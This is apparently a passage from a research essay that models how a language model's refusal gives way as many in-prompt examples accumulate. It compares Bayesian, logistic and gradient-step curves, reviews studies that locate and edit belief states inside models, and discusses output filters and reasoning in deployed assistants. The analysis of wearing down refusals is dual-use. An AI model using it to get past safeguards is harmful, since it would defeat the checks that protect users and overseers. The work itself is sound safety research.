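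One rival is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of examples, where the same shift in log-odds divides the number of examples needed instead of subtracting from it. If that curve starts at 2% after one example and also crosses over at 13 examples, adding the description moves the crossover to about 4. Another rival, a power law for −log P, has no term for the description, so researchers would have to fit a new constant and could not predict the description's effect.

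Comparisons like this are fair only if the formulas have about the same number of parameters. Arora and colleagues came close on their synthetic data, where for five sources their Bayesian formula had 16 parameters, the power law 15, and the logistic curve and a bounded power law 20 each. The bounded power law fitted the whole curves slightly better than the Bayesian formula but had more than twice the Bayesian formula's error when extrapolating from the first 5%. That could be because of its extra parameters, so the comparison with the plain power law is better evidence. But this test only added examples to the same kind of prompt and did not try a new kind.

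Prompt length also matters. Suppose the gardening model starts at log-odds of −4 and each example adds 0.03 under the two-mode formula. Under the gradient-step account, with a step size of 0.03, each example adds 0.03 × (1 − p), where p is the current probability of answering. Adding up these small steps gives

z + e^z = −4 + e^(−4) + 0.03 · n

where z is the log-odds of answering after n examples. Both curves have two parameters, the starting point and the size of a step.

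| Examples | Two-mode formula | Gradient steps | Trials needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | impossible |
| 30 | 4.3% | 4.2% | about 400,000 |
| 100 | 27% | 22% | about 840 |
| 200 | 88% | 61% | about 30 |

Each trial is one independent question that the model either answers or declines. The figures in the last column are based on accepting roughly a 5% chance of picking the wrong curve.

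The last row is too optimistic because it assumes both curves are known in advance. If the gradient-step account is true, a two-mode curve with a smaller step could also pass through 61% at 200 examples. Researchers would need about 20,000 trials at each of 0, 30 and 200 examples to reject every two-mode curve with 95% power at the 5% significance level. They would need only about 200 trials at each point if they used 100, 200 and 400 examples instead. Short prompts require more trials because answers are rare and the two curves are nearly parallel in that range.

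Reading the probability of an answer directly from the model would remove sampling noise and leave only the differences between questions. A discount for later examples would give the Bayesian formula a third parameter that could account for much of the bend, so the rival would need a third parameter too. Very long prompts are also a problem because Arora and colleagues found that many models got worse near the limit of how much text they can take in, so they discarded the last tenth of each prompt.

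### Find the belief and change it

The strongest version of the claim says that something inside the network tracks the posterior. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on small Transformers trained on text from hidden Markov models. An observer who knows the process can calculate a belief state, the posterior over its hidden states, and update it after each token x:

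new belief = (old belief · T_x) / (sum of the entries of old belief · T_x)

The matrix T_x holds the probability, for each pair of hidden states, of moving from the first to the second while emitting x. For one process, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the network's activations and used linear regression to map them to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations and became clearer over training. It disappeared when they paired the activations with the wrong belief states.

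Shai and colleagues tested whether the activations encode more than next-token probabilities. They used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Several of its belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between belief states in the network matched distances between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

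*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models were given sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear regression recovered the belief states from the activations with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. For many of the processes, the activations held more information about the belief state than next-token probabilities could explain.

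They then changed the belief state inside the models over the last ten letters. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, especially when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. This experiment is much closer to the required test than Chlon and colleagues' work on counts of coin flips. But the belief state includes information about the next token, and Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that this information alone could explain the shift. They also chose processes that the models could predict well, and the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions settled.

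Steering activations in a straight line could also make a coherent posterior look incoherent, if the model represents its belief about refusal along a curved surface. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 lists of numbers from a normal distribution and found that its activations lay along curved surfaces as the mean or the spread changed. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predictions much too spread out around 500. Steering along the curved surface largely avoided this.

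Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows the correct posterior. *Stories in Space* (2026) defines a belief state over six emotions at each point in a story, but a story has no exact answer to compare it with. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that behave like a probability distribution over a few alternatives. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the distribution predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also had a strong steering result, scoring 0.419 compared with at most 0.358 for random groups. That group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

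Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated natural-looking text with a known posterior. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. Because the switching probabilities were known, Jerpelea could calculate the exact posterior over the eight directions at every token. A small Transformer trained on the documents tracked this posterior with an R² of 0.49. Its most probable direction was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact posterior.

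A control network, trained on text in which any state could follow any other, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Much of the result therefore came from recognising the states rather than learning their order. The two networks did equally well before the first switch in each document, as expected if the remaining difference comes from learning that order.

Researchers could use the same method with two speakers, one who usually answers gardening questions and one who usually declines them. They would choose the prior, calculate the posterior, find it in the model's activations and change it. Suppose the declining speaker answers 5% of the time and the answering speaker 90%. Raising the internal probability of the answering speaker from 0.2 to 0.5 should then raise the rate of answers from 22% to 47.5%. It should also shift other traits that distinguish the speakers, such as vocabulary,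 by amounts calculated from the same change in probability. If the model instead had a switch that controlled only refusal, changing it would not affect those traits.

### Obstacles in deployed systems

Developers of the leading assistants do not publish their training text, so outsiders can't measure the priors from it. Tice et al. and Chang et al. could control the training data only because they worked with models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. A result at that size might not hold for much larger models, which may be closer to the Bayesian ideal.

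Many current assistants also reason before they answer. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then an average over every reasoning text r that the model might write:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, r) · p(r | x), summed over every r

Each reasoning text the model writes adds evidence that affects its final answer. If half of the texts lead to a 2% chance of answering and half to a 98% chance, the overall rate is 50%, even though the outcome is nearly certain once the reasoning is written. Researchers would need to sample many reasoning texts for each prompt, or hold the reasoning fixed and test only the final step. Tice and colleagues did not include reasoning training, so their results don't cover this case.

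Some services add a separate filter that blocks outputs after the model has written them. If a filter blocks 90% of the answers on some subject, a model that answers 80% of the time will appear to answer 8% of the time. A filter that becomes stricter with longer prompts could make the curve fall. Gardening questions avoid this problem because filters are unlikely to block them, but they wouldn't measure how well the whole system resists real attacks.

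Averages can also hide incoherent behaviour. Suppose the model switches abruptly from always declining to always answering each gardening question, after 20 examples for some questions and 80 for others. The average answer rate would still rise smoothly, and a Bayesian formula might fit it well, even though the model never had an intermediate probability of answering any question. Bigelow and colleagues compare their better fit to averages with findings from cognitive science that groups of people can behave optimally even when individuals do not.

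Sampling each prompt repeatedly would distinguish gradual updating from abrupt switching. If half of all responses are refusals, gradual updating implies that many individual prompts produce a mixture of answers and refusals, while abrupt switching implies that each prompt produces almost entirely one or the other. Chang and colleagues' 20 responses per prompt would be enough to tell them apart, but a benchmark with one response per prompt would not.
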